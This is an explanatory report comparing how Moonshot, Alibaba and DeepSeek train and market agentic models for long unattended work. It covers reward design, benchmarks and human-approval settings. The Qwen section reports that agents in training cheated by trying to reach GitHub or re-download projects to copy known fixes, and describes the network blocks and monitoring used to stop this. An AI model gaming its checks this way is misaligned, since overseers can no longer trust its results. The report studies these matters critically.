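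The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the model learned to direct subagents. This part of training changes only the lead agent, which the team calls the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the lead agent receives their reports as it would receive search results. The team froze them because a final score doesn't show which agents deserve the credit. The answer can be correct even if one subagent made a mistake, or wrong even if some of them succeeded.

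The lead agent's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task. Used alone, it tended to leave the lead agent doing everything, so r_parallel adds a reward for starting subagents. But a model can collect this reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term, r_finish, rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, after which only r_perf counts.

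The team also limited what it calls critical steps. For each stage of the work, this measure adds the lead agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent. The limit rewards a good division of labour more than a large number of subagents. For example, if the lead agent takes one step to start three subagents, which then need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 critical steps, although the agents took 63 in total. Splitting the 40-step job into two equal halves would reduce the count to 21, but starting more subagents on small tasks would not reduce it.

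Moonshot trained K2.5 on tasks that were hard to finish in sequence, such as searching many sources at once or reading large sets of documents. The model learned to delegate through practice, without being told to work in parallel in any of the training prompts. K2.5 may therefore use a swarm of agents even if the user didn't ask for one.

Using a swarm of subagents raised K2.5's score from 60.6 to 78.4 on BrowseComp and from 72.7 to 79.0 on WideSearch, which involves gathering many items of information. But a single K2.5 that discarded its history once its history grew too long scored 74.9 on BrowseComp, so better handling of memory could achieve most of the gain on that benchmark. The advertised speed-up of 4.5 times is for the most demanding target that the team plotted on WideSearch. At the easiest targets, the speed-up was about three times.

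The user of a swarm sets the overall goal, but the lead agent writes up to 100 smaller goals, which a person sees beforehand only if the harness displays them. "Self-directed" describes how the model organises its work toward the user's goal. By the end of training, the model's reward depended only on completing the task it had received.

### K2.6: from tool calls to hours and days

Moonshot started to measure autonomy in time when it released K2.6 in April 2026. The launch post, *Kimi K2.6*, describes two long coding runs. In one, K2.6 set up a small Qwen model on a Mac and used Zig, an uncommon programming language, to rewrite the software that runs it. Over more than 12 hours and 4,000 tool calls, K2.6 raised the model's speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens (pieces of text) per second, about 20% faster than LM Studio, an existing program for the same job.

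In the other run, K2.6 worked for 13 hours on exchange-core, an open-source program that matches buyers and sellers on a financial exchange. It tried 12 strategies, changed more than 4,000 lines of code and nearly tripled one measure of throughput. Moonshot writes that the model "autonomously overhauled" the program, "acting as an expert systems architect". The post reports speeds before and after but doesn't mention whether anyone confirmed that the faster version still matched orders correctly, or whether the program's maintainers wanted the changes.

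Yicai Global's *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K2.6, Pushing Boundaries in Coding, Multi-Agent Capabilities* presents this single run as a general ability. Citing the company's disclosures, it reports that K2.6 can handle continuous coding for up to 13 hours. One successful run shows that K2.6 can code for that long, but not how often such runs fail, which a user who leaves the model working overnight would want to know.

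Moonshot's longest example is an agent that its engineers used for five days to monitor systems and respond to incidents. The company published the agent's work log after removing sensitive information. Five days of monitoring differ from five days of programming because a monitoring agent spends much of its time waiting, and the incidents may have little to do with one another. The example is still useful evidence because the agent did real work on systems Moonshot depends on.

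Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists "proactive autonomous execution" among the model's abilities. The launch post uses "proactive" to describe agents that run around the clock in the background, managing schedules and working across several applications. Once a person has set up such an agent, an alert or a calendar entry can start a task without a new instruction. This is more autonomy than in the concert example, where the user asked for one plan and received it.

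In another demonstration, K2.6 found 30 shops in Los Angeles that had no website and built a page for each. Moonshot AI calls this "opportunity discovery", which suggests that the model came up with the business idea itself. But the post doesn't include the prompt, and the user may well have asked for shops without websites.

In the same post, Moonshot raises the swarm's limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. It gives K2.5's limit as 1,500 steps, although the K2.5 post counted 1,500 tool calls. Moonshot also introduces Claw Groups, in which people share a workspace with agents that belong to different owners, while K2.6 assigns the tasks and reassigns them when an agent gets stuck. Here Moonshot calls people and AI "genuine partners" and thanks the agents that helped with its marketing.

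DoorDash's chief technology officer wrote that the company delegates "lower-level work" to K2.6, according to Fortune (2026). That description suggests a junior assistant more than a partner or an expert architect, although it is one remark about one company's use.

### K3 and "minimal human oversight"

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. In both the launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), and the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot describes the model as "operating with minimal human oversight" during long engineering sessions. The post says K3 "can sustain" such sessions, while the card says it "sustains" them. Moonshot doesn't explain in either document how much oversight counts as minimal. News reports, including Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, repeated the claim.

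The phrase is a little more cautious than one in the K2.6 post, where Moonshot described improvements in work that required "sustained autonomous operation without human oversight". Moonshot also warns in K3's launch post that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf.

Moonshot trained K3 for long tasks. *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's technical report, attributes its "robust long-horizon execution" in the abstract to reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding work. The infrastructure supported training runs of up to a million tokens and preserved the sandbox's state, so the model could practise on jobs far longer than a single exchange.

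The launch post supports the claim with several showcase runs.

| Task | Length | Result reported by Moonshot | What Moonshot checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up GPU kernels | Up to 24 hours | Close to Claude Fable 5 and well ahead of three other closed models | Speed and numerical accuracy, in identical sandboxes |
| Writing a GPU compiler | Not stated | As fast as established compilers, or faster, on supported tests | Speed, and a small training run compared with a reference |
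| Designing a chip | 48 hours | A 4 mm² design running at 100 MHz | Timing and simulated output |
| Reproducing an astrophysics result | About 2 hours | Over 3,000 lines of code and an interactive dashboard | Cross-checks against more than 20 papers, done by K3 |

The kernel test is the best controlled. Kernels are small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips, and a faster one saves money every time it runs. Moonshot AI gave each model the same four tasks, the same sandbox and the same 24-hour limit, although a third party ran Claude Fable 5. Most of the models gained speed in some runs by calculating slightly less precisely, within a tolerance Moonshot had set. The result doesn't show how much of the 24 hours K3 used. Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in K3's development.

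In the chip run, K3 "built, optimized, and verified" a design for running a tiny language model. The design met its timing requirements, meaning signals would arrive within each clock cycle, and produced more than 8,700 tokens per second in simulation. Moonshot calls this an early proof of concept and doesn't report manufacturing the chip. K3 verified its own design using standard open-source chip-design software. Such software can catch many errors no matter who runs it, but K3 apparently also chose what to test.

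According to third-party research notes titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot released the code for the compiler and the chip, and labelled both as demonstrations rather than products. Outsiders can therefore assess these two runs more easily than K2.6's five days of monitoring, for which Moonshot published only an edited log.

In the astrophysics task, K3 studied relations between properties of neutron stars that hold almost regardless of what the stars are made of. It reviewed the literature, wrote the calculations and tested more than 300 models of dense matter. Moonshot AI estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks. Because the relations were already known, K3 could check its results against published ones, which a researcher working on a new question couldn't do. K3 also reported inconsistencies in published formulas, but Moonshot AI doesn't say in the post whether an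 astrophysicist confirmed them.

Two further examples are harder to judge because the post gives no running time or independent check of the content for either. In one, K3 built an interactive website on 42 years of the specialised-chip industry, using more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches and going through over 120 rounds of what Moonshot calls "recursive self-improvement". In AI research that term normally means AI systems improving AI systems, but here the model was revising a website. In the other, K3 directed more than 20 subagents in an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events.

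### What the scores add

Moonshot's scores on agentic benchmarks rose quickly over its three 2026 releases. BrowseComp tests web research, OSWorld-Verified tests operating a computer through its screen, and APEX-Agents tests professional tasks, including investment banking.

| Benchmark | K2.5 | K2.6 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, with memory management | 74.9 | 83.2 | 91.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 63.3 | 73.1 | 84.8 |
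| Terminal-Bench (version 2.0; 2.1 for K3) | 50.8 | 66.7 | 88.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 11.5 | 27.9 | 41.0 |

Modest changes in test settings between releases can't explain gains this large and consistent. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.8 for K2 to 80.2 for K2.6, and K3's model card omits that test.

K3 is also close to the best closed models of its time, though Moonshot acknowledges that it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that, of the models in its table, K3 scored highest on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, with 42.0 against 39.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35.0 for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 might have scored higher if it had not hit "fallbacks", which the card counts alongside refusals, on 35% of the tasks.

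The same table gives reason for caution about minimal oversight. K3 passed 28.3% of Agents' Last Exam, and the best model listed passed 29.6%. On a test of banking customer service, K3 led all the listed models with a score of 33.4. Benchmark designers choose hard tasks, so users may see far fewer failures in everyday work. But someone who leaves the model alone for two days needs a way to tell failure from success, and the showcase runs include only successes.

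Moonshot AI reports that K2.6, given three attempts at each task in a test called Claw Eval, scores 80.9 when one success is enough and 62.3 when all three attempts must succeed. The lower score measures consistency, so it is the better guide for someone who will run a task once without watching it.

The harness made little difference in the two comparisons in K3's model card. On the programming test DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, and 67.3 in a much simpler one. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, it scored 73.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 72.9 in Kimi Code. K3's ability to choose its own steps therefore seems to carry over well to other software. These comparisons measure only task success, so they don't show whether K3 respects limits equally well in every harness.

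### Where does a person approve?

Moonshot answers most of the six comparison questions in its descriptions of individual runs, but it says almost nothing about human approval. In their showcase runs, the K2, K2.6 and K3 launch posts describe people giving the task and receiving the result, but not approving any step in between. K3's teaser video went through "multiple rounds of revision", but Moonshot doesn't say whether a person asked for them.

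The engineers probably checked on the agent during the five days it handled their monitoring, and Moonshot had little reason to describe such checks in a launch post. But a reader who wants to copy the set-up can learn from the post how long the model worked and how many calls it made, but not which actions it could take without human approval.

The K2.6 post comes closest to giving people a continuing role, since members of a Claw Group work alongside the agents. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing cyberattack material from the model's training data, The Next Web reported. How well Kimi works in a team is separate from how long it can work alone. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro failed all six runs of a teamwork test, in which it agreed with a teammate's choice of runway without asking for the fact that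 would have ruled that runway out.

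## How does Alibaba describe Qwen3-Coder and its successors?

In July 2025 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, presented Qwen3-Coder as a model that developers could hand programming work to. By August 2026 Alibaba (2026) was advertising a Qwen model that had spent 16 days on one software project, and described the model as operating "without human intervention". Alibaba's wording moved from helping a developer toward working alone. But its tests and documentation suggest that how long a Qwen model works alone depends on the surrounding software and on a setting the user can change with a keystroke.

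### The launch materials of July 2025

Alibaba's Qwen team introduced Qwen3-Coder in a launch post titled *Qwen3-Coder* on 22 July 2025 (Qwen, 2025). The team calls the model "our most agentic code model to date" and says it roughly matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on agentic work.

The post shows the model acting in some passages and a developer acting in others. In the part about training, the model plans, uses tools, receives feedback and makes decisions. In the part about use, a developer installs a program and enjoys some "vibe coding" with Qwen. People set the goals: in the post's one sample prompt, the user requests a web page for an online bookstore and leaves the design and code to the model.

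Qwen gives no figure for how long the model can run unattended. The post uses "long-horizon" only to name a kind of training, and it gives no tool-call counts like those in Moonshot's K2 post of the same month. It also doesn't mention human approval. It includes set-up instructions for three harnesses (Qwen Code, Claude Code and Cline) but no advice on what to let the model do in them. The closest it comes to stating a limit is describing Qwen Code as a "research-purpose CLI tool" (a program run by typing commands in a terminal).

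Alibaba Cloud gives people a larger role in its announcement of the same model. It says Qwen Code lets developers "delegate engineering tasks to AI using natural language". Developers who delegate a task choose it but give up control of the steps, which fits the launch post's account of a model that plans and decides. Alibaba Cloud credits agentic coding with "more autonomous" workflows and, in the next sentence, calls Qwen3-Coder "a valuable tool for global developers". It apparently saw no conflict between the two descriptions, though it doesn't base any argument about responsibility on the word "tool". BusinessWorld's *Alibaba launches open-source AI coding model* also combines them, using "coding tool" in its first sentence and explaining agentic coding as AI systems working independently.

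### How did Qwen train a model to finish coding tasks?

The launch post sums up the method as "Hard to Solve, Easy to Verify". Writing a correct program can take hours, but a computer can often check it in seconds by running tests. Qwen argues that this makes all coding tasks, not just competition puzzles, suitable for reinforcement learning.

Training on tasks with many steps also requires environments where the model can edit files, run commands and see the results. The Qwen team built a system on Alibaba's cloud that could run 20,000 of these environments in parallel. Qwen3-Coder's score came from running real code, whereas much of Kimi K2's training used simulated tools and a judge model.

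The launch post doesn't explain where the tasks came from, but the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) does for a smaller open-weight successor. The team took GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) and split each into the buggy code, the fix and the tests. An agent then built a working environment and a script that had to tell the buggy version from the fixed one. The team also planted bugs in working code, and kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing the change solved the problem. That produced about 800,000 tasks.

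In an invented example, an online shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more, but its code checks for orders *above* €50. A customer who spends exactly €50 has to pay for delivery and complains. The model receives the complaint and the code. It searches for the delivery rule, corrects the comparison, runs the program and stops. A test the model hasn't seen then places a €50 order. If delivery is free and the other tests pass, the model earns the reward.

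The model would earn the same reward for rewriting half the file, or for adding a special case for €50 that leaves the next programmer puzzled. The test also doesn't check whether the shop wanted free delivery at €50, because whoever wrote the test had already decided that. A developer at work might well ask, but the model has little reason to learn to ask from this kind of training, since the score depends on the finished code and nobody is there to answer.

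The Qwen Team writes that a correct outcome doesn't guarantee good reasoning or good use of tools along the way. It added a penalty for runs that exceed a maximum number of turns and another for badly formed tool calls. Both make the model more efficient, but neither checks whether a step was safe or whether the user would have wanted it. An earlier training stage, in which a judge model ranked answers, made the model more proactive at "anticipating follow-up user needs and driving task completion".

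Rewarding results also led the model to cheat. The real fix for a GitHub bug is usually public, so an agent can copy it instead of working it out. The team removed later versions of the code from the environments, but as training went on, agents tried to reconnect to GitHub or download the project again. Cutting off the network would have prevented legitimate work such as installing packages, so the team instead blocked any tool call that combined a link to a code repository with a network command, and told the agent why. After reviewing runs by hand, the team concluded that this had effectively ended the cheating.

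During the same training, the average run grew from 50 turns to 130. The Qwen team calls this an emergent long-horizon ability. It is good evidence that a model can learn to persist by being rewarded for finishing, without long written examples to imitate at that stage.

*Qwen3.7*, a May 2026 post by Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team, describes Qwen3.7-Max taking over some of the work of checking training runs for cheating. Over more than 80 hours, the model reviewed runs, added 13 detection rules and flagged 1,618 cases. In 2025, Qwen had listed self-improvement of its coding agent as something it was still exploring. The 2026 post presents the monitoring as contributing to the model's "continuous self-improvement".

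### Who approves a step in Qwen Code?

Willison notes that Qwen Code, the harness Alibaba released with Qwen3-Coder, began as a modified copy of Google's Gemini CLI, whose licence allows this. According to Morph's *Qwen Code CLI*, when the model requests a tool, a scheduler in the harness checks the approval mode before the tool runs.

Mintlify describes four modes. Qwen Code's *Approval Mode*, a 2026 page of the program's documentation, adds a fifth, called auto.

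| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading and analysis | The model cannot edit files or run commands |
| Default | Reading | The user approves file edits and shell commands |
| Auto-edit | Reading and file edits | The user approves shell commands |
| Auto | Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder | A language model decides whether to approve |
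| YOLO | Everything | None are left |

The documentation recommends default mode for most development, and YOLO "only for trusted automation in controlled environments". On Feng and colleagues' scale, default mode is close to level 4, where the user approves consequential actions, and YOLO is close to level 5, where the user can only watch or stop the agent. Users can cycle through the modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab (Tab on Windows).

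In auto mode, a tool call can run without a person approving it. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* explains that a language model classifier evaluates the tool calls that simpler rules haven't already allowed. *Permissions*, from the documentation for Qoder, another Alibaba coding product, recommends a similar mode for unattended work and states that "Authorization is decided by the agent." A separate classifier may catch mistakes that the working model misses, but by choosing the mode, the user approves a policy rather than each step.

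The launch post called Qwen Code a research-purpose tool. By 2026, the project's introductory file described it as an "open-source AI agent that lives in your terminal."

### Is the autonomy in the weights, the harness or the settings?

The best evidence that the model's autonomy comes from its weights is a run that Qwen describes in the Qwen3.7 post. Qwen3.7-Max spent about 35 hours speeding up a kernel for a type of chip absent from its training data. People supplied a task description, the existing code and a script that measured each attempt. The model then made 1,158 tool calls and tested 432 versions of the kernel. The final version ran ten times as fast as the reference.

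Qwen gave other models the same task under identical conditions. GLM 5.1 achieved a speed-up of 7.3 times, Kimi K2.6 5.0, DeepSeek V4 Pro 3.3 and Qwen3.6-Plus 1.1. Some stopped early, because the harness ended a session once a model had gone five rounds without a tool call. Qwen describes this as the model having "voluntarily ended the session". The same rule applied to every model, so the difference in persistence came from the models. This is a single task that Qwen chose, and its score was unusually clear. Without the measuring script, no model could have told whether its latest version was an improvement.

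Qwen3-Coder-Next's performance can depend heavily on the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 36.2 in its best harness and 25.8 in Qwen Code, Alibaba's own harness. The effect depends on the task, since its SWE-bench Verified scores in three harnesses were within a point of each other. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* found that what a model learned in one harness often transferred poorly to another. One reason is that each harness has its own format for tool calls, and a model that gets the format wrong can't act.

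Qwen responded by training the model on many formats. In an in-house test of five coding programs, Qwen3-Coder-Next followed the required format 92.7% of the time on average, against 71.3% for Kimi K2. For Qwen3.7, the team separated the task, the harness and the checking program so that it could recombine them and give the model the same task in different harnesses. Skills that used to depend on a particular harness become part of the weights and are available wherever the weights are used. Permission still depends on the harness, so the same weights will run a whole task in YOLO mode but stop at the first file edit in default mode.

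Alibaba writes that Qwen3.8-Max "autonomously executed" a 16-day project, building an agent program called oh-my-cli from scratch by writing code, testing it and reading the logs. But the work also drew on user feedback, so people influenced the result even if nobody directed the steps. Alibaba doesn't name the harness or its approval settings in the announcement, so downloaders can learn little from the run about how the model will behave in a plain terminal.

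The downloadable model also differs from the one in the press release. Qwen writes on the model card that the open weights handle only text, while the hosted Qwen3.8-Max adds image input, official built-in tools and a longer default memory for each session.

### From assistant to colleague

Alibaba's wording changed mostly between April and August 2026, starting with a closed-weight model. Early that year, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* introduced an open-weight model as "empowering developers and enterprises to achieve significantly greater productivity". For Qwen3.6-Plus, Alibaba Cloud still wrote about turning requirements into code "right where developers already work". Both descriptions present the model as helping a person do the job.

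When Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max in May, it described the start of an era defined by "a model that completes complex engineering tasks on its own". Computer Weekly's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.7 Max at inaugural Singapore conference* reports that Alibaba's key message at the launch was that AI is progressing from a tool that summarises knowledge to a "digital workforce capable of taking independent action". This description claims much more autonomy than the "valuable tool" of the previous July. It is also a sales message to companies that might pay for such a workforce, and the Qwen3.7 post still calls the model the reader's "advanced coworker".

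| Model | Released | Weights | How Alibaba describes the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | Open | Developers "delegate engineering tasks" |
| Qwen3.5 | Early 2026 | Open | Developers become more productive |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Closed | A "fully autonomous" 35-hour run |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, text only | A 16-day project, "without human intervention" |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed | An "always-on AI colleague" |

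*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba had kept the weights of its top models closed since late 2025. Qwen3.8 was an exception, and it brought the stronger language about autonomy into an open release. The press release says the model works without human intervention, while the model card more cautiously describes "stronger autonomous planning" and tasks carried through to completion "with greater reliability". The scores in the card support the more cautious description. Qwen3.8-Max passed 27.3% of the tasks in Automation-Bench and 27.0% of Agents' Last Exam, up from 11.8% on the latter for Qwen3.7-Max. That is a large improvement in three months, but a model left alone with work this hard would still fail more often than it succeeded.

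Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). A post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), adds that Qwen plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly. Newzroom dot Africa (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud launches an AI built to run long, multi-tool enterprise workflows*, quotes the company's phrase "always-on AI colleague", which suggests a system that works continuously and alongside people.

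*通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (Yang, 2026) describes a new feature called "Live Delivery", in which the model hands over a usable first version early and then extends it in response to the user's comments. Alibaba released the plug-in for this as open source, so developers have access to the feedback step even though the model's weights are not available.

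## How did DeepSeek's description of its models change from R1 to V4?

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, now markets its models mainly for agent work. It says less about unattended work than Moonshot or Alibaba do. Its main release notes give no running times or tool-call counts, and it describes how its agents learn and fail mostly in its technical reports.

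### From reasoning scores to agent scores

The titles of DeepSeek's early papers emphasise cost and reasoning. The company called V2, its main model of early 2024, "strong, economical, and efficient", and the R1 paper's title describes using reinforcement learning to encourage reasoning. R1 writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, which helps with mathematics and programming.

According to DeepSeek's change log, *更新日志* (2026), its reasoning model did not support function calling (tool calls) until May 2025, four months after R1's release. Until then, a harness would have had to pick R1's tool requests out of ordinary text. DeepSeek's general chat model already supported function calling, but the company was still fixing problems with it in March 2025.

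The scores that DeepSeek lists in the log changed too.

| Release | Date | Scores in the change log |
|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Four, on knowledge, science, mathematics and coding problems |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Four of a similar kind, plus a customer-service agent test |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Three, all on agent tasks |
| V4-Flash | July 2026 | Nine, all on agent tasks |
| V4-Pro | August 2026 | Ten, nine of them on agent tasks |

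DeepSeek announced V3.1 as "our first step toward the agent era!", a fairly modest claim, but didn't explain what the agent era would be. It attributed the model's better tool use and multi-step work to further training. It also said the model accepts requests in Anthropic's format, so developers can connect it to software written for Claude. V3.1 scored 66.0 on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as Kimi K2 a month earlier, and 31.3 on Terminal-Bench.

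### V3.2: practice in invented settings

In December 2025 DeepSeek (2025) launched V3.2 and a variant, V3.2-Speciale, as "Reasoning-first models built for agents". The description fits V3.2 better than Speciale, which couldn't make tool calls and so was no use as an agent. Speciale was DeepSeek's strongest reasoner and reached gold-medal level in international mathematics and programming contests.

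The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) begins by acknowledging that the gap between open and closed models seems to be widening. It says that open models lag markedly as agents, both in following instructions and in handling unfamiliar situations. To address this, the team used more reinforcement learning, on a much larger collection of practice tasks. The computing budget for training after the initial text-prediction stage was more than 10% of the budget for that stage.

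| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| General agent tasks | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

The release note advertises "1,800+ environments & 85k+ complex instructions", which is easy to misread as two descriptions of the same material. The 1,827 generated environments contain only the 4,417 general tasks, about 5% of the total. Most of the training tasks were web search and code repair with real software.

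An agent built the generated environments. Given a category such as travel planning, it collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for looking things up. It wrote a simple task, a solution and a program to check the solution, then made the task harder step by step, adding tools if the existing ones weren't enough. Moonshot had generated tasks for Kimi K2 in a similar way, but with a judge model grading the attempts instead of a program.

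The team's published example is a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. An answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with Qwen's coding tasks.

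The model has less discretion here than K2 had in the London concert plan. The user has already decided how to trade comfort against price, so the model chooses only what to look up and which valid combination to submit. None of the example's 15 tools books anything or spends money, so the model gets no practice asking before it pays.

This kind of practice carried over to other settings. When DeepSeek trained an early version of V3.2 only on the generated general tasks, the model improved substantially on Tau2-bench and two other tests of tool use. Training only on search and code didn't improve those scores. The generated tasks were also hard enough to be useful. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%.

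### Keeping the reasoning between tool calls

R1 discarded its reasoning when the next message arrived. In an agent, every tool result arrives as a message, so the model has to reason through the whole problem again after each call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning through a series of tool calls and discards it only when the user writes something new. In the Hangzhou example, once the model has worked out that a luxury hotel leaves 350 yuan for meals, it can still use that conclusion ten look-ups later.

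A side effect is that if a user steps in with a correction halfway through a task, V3.2 loses its reasoning so far, though it keeps the record of its tool calls and their results. According to the V4 technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the newer models keep their reasoning across user messages as well, as long as they are working with tools. DeepSeek says it made this change to avoid wasting tokens and to keep a coherent line of thought over long tasks. The change probably also makes the model easier to supervise, since a user can now correct it without making it restart its reasoning.

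### Scoring an attempt against its group

DeepSeek trains its agents with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt *i* receives a reward, R_i. The training program then calculates the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

A_i = R_i − mean(R)

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. On agent tasks, V3.2's reward depended mainly on the outcome. The team also penalised length and rewarded the model for sticking to one language.

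Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model makes four attempts at the Hangzhou trip. Two fail the check and score 0. One passes quickly and scores 1. The fourth passes after a very long run, and the length penalty lowers its score to 0.8. The average is (1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.45.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Passes quickly | 1.0 | +0.55 |
| Passes slowly | 0.8 | +0.35 |
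| Fails | 0 | −0.45 |
| Fails | 0 | −0.45 |

The slow attempt still has a positive advantage, so training encourages all its steps, including the needless ones. The method gives every step in an attempt the same advantage because it doesn't identify which steps led to success. If the other three attempts had all passed quickly, the average would be 0.95 and the slow attempt's advantage would be −0.15, so training would discourage it.

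If all four attempts failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the outcome. This is probably why the team kept only the generated tasks that the model had solved at least once in 100 attempts.

### V3.2's scores and its redundant checking

V3.2 was the strongest open-weight agent in DeepSeek's comparison, and on some tests it beat leading closed models.

| Test | V3.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
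|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.1 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.4 | 35.7 | 35.2 | 42.8 |
| Tau2-bench | 80.3 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| MCP-Mark (tool use) | 38.0 | 20.4 | 50.9 | 33.3 |
| Tool-Decathlon (long tool-use tasks) | 35.2 | 17.6 | 29.0 | 38.6 |

These are DeepSeek's own measurements, though government evaluators have also tested its models. The Tau2-bench average combines scores ranging from 63.8 on airline cases to 96.2 on telecoms cases, and V3.2 itself simulated the customer. The choice of harness hardly affected the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, which was between 72 and 74 in every harness the team tried. It mattered more on Terminal-Bench, where V3.2 scored 46.4 in the Claude Code harness and 39.3 in Terminus with its reasoning switched off. Terminus delivers tool results as if they were user messages, which would make V3.2 discard its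 reasoning after every call.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes a fault. The model "frequently engages in redundant self-verification", meaning that it repeatedly checks its work, and its runs become so long that they exceed its context window of 128,000 tokens. This lowered its scores, particularly on tasks involving GitHub and web browsers, and the paper presents it as something users should take into account. The paper doesn't explain the cause, but the scoring method used in training may have contributed, because a run that succeeds after ten unnecessary checks can still earn a positive advantage.

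This is a serious weakness in an unattended agent, although users would want some checking. A person watching could tell the model that the work is finished, but without one it may run out of memory before it delivers anything.

The team's workaround was to clear space when the model's memory was 80% full. Deleting all earlier tool calls raised the score on BrowseComp, a web-research test, from 51.4 to 67.6. Summarising the earlier work instead gave 60.2, with runs averaging 364 steps. Moonshot had advertised K2 Thinking's 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls only a month before, but DeepSeek left its similar figure in a section on memory management, where it called the summarising method relatively inefficient.

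### V4: a release note and a more cautious report

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, both with a context window of a million tokens, about eight times V3.2's limit. *DeepSeek-V4* says this makes long-horizon tasks more feasible, mainly because V4-Pro needs only 27% of V3.2's computation per token at that length.

The release note has two entries under "Dedicated Optimizations for Agent Capabilities". In the first, DeepSeek writes that V4 works with "leading AI agents like Claude Code, OpenClaw & OpenCode". Other organisations make these harnesses, so at this point DeepSeek was offering a model for other people's agents. In the second, it writes that V4 is "already driving our in-house agentic coding".

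That second entry is the closest the note comes to a claim about autonomy in practice. A company that relies on its own model has a reason to notice when it fails, so the statement deserves some credence. But "driving" could mean that V4 writes most of DeepSeek's code with little supervision, or that programmers use it all day and review every change. DeepSeek doesn't state in the note what share of its code V4 writes, and doesn't mention review.

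It ends with a commitment to "longtermism" and to "our ultimate goal of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work). "Longtermism" here probably means patience in business rather than the ethical view of that name. The sentence describes what the company wants to build eventually, not V4 itself.

The note advertises "performance rivaling the world's top closed-source models", but in the report the team writes that, on public agent tests, V4-Pro matches Kimi K2.6 and other leading open models and is slightly worse than the best closed ones. In DeepSeek's internal evaluation, V4-Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5.

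The report also explains how V4 acquired its agent skills. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train separate expert models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of these experts. The single model made its own attempts, and training moved its choice of each token toward the relevant expert's choice. This gives much more detailed feedback than one score for a whole attempt.

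The models practised in sandboxes, where they could run commands safely. DeepSeek's platform can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, and it logs every command and result in each. The team can trace any change back to the command that caused it, or replay a whole session. A supervisor would find such a log very useful, but it is part of DeepSeek's training system, so people who download V4's weights have to set up their own logging.

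### The later updates

DeepSeek replaced the previews with finished versions in the summer of 2026. The finished V4-Flash had the same architecture and size as its preview, and DeepSeek says it redid only the post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. On agent tests, the finished V4-Flash far outperformed the preview of the larger V4-Pro. This is strong evidence that agent ability comes from training on tasks as well as from model size.

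V4-Pro followed on 13 August, scoring 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 62.7 on DeepSWE. It passed only 25.7% of Agents' Last Exam, close to the results of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

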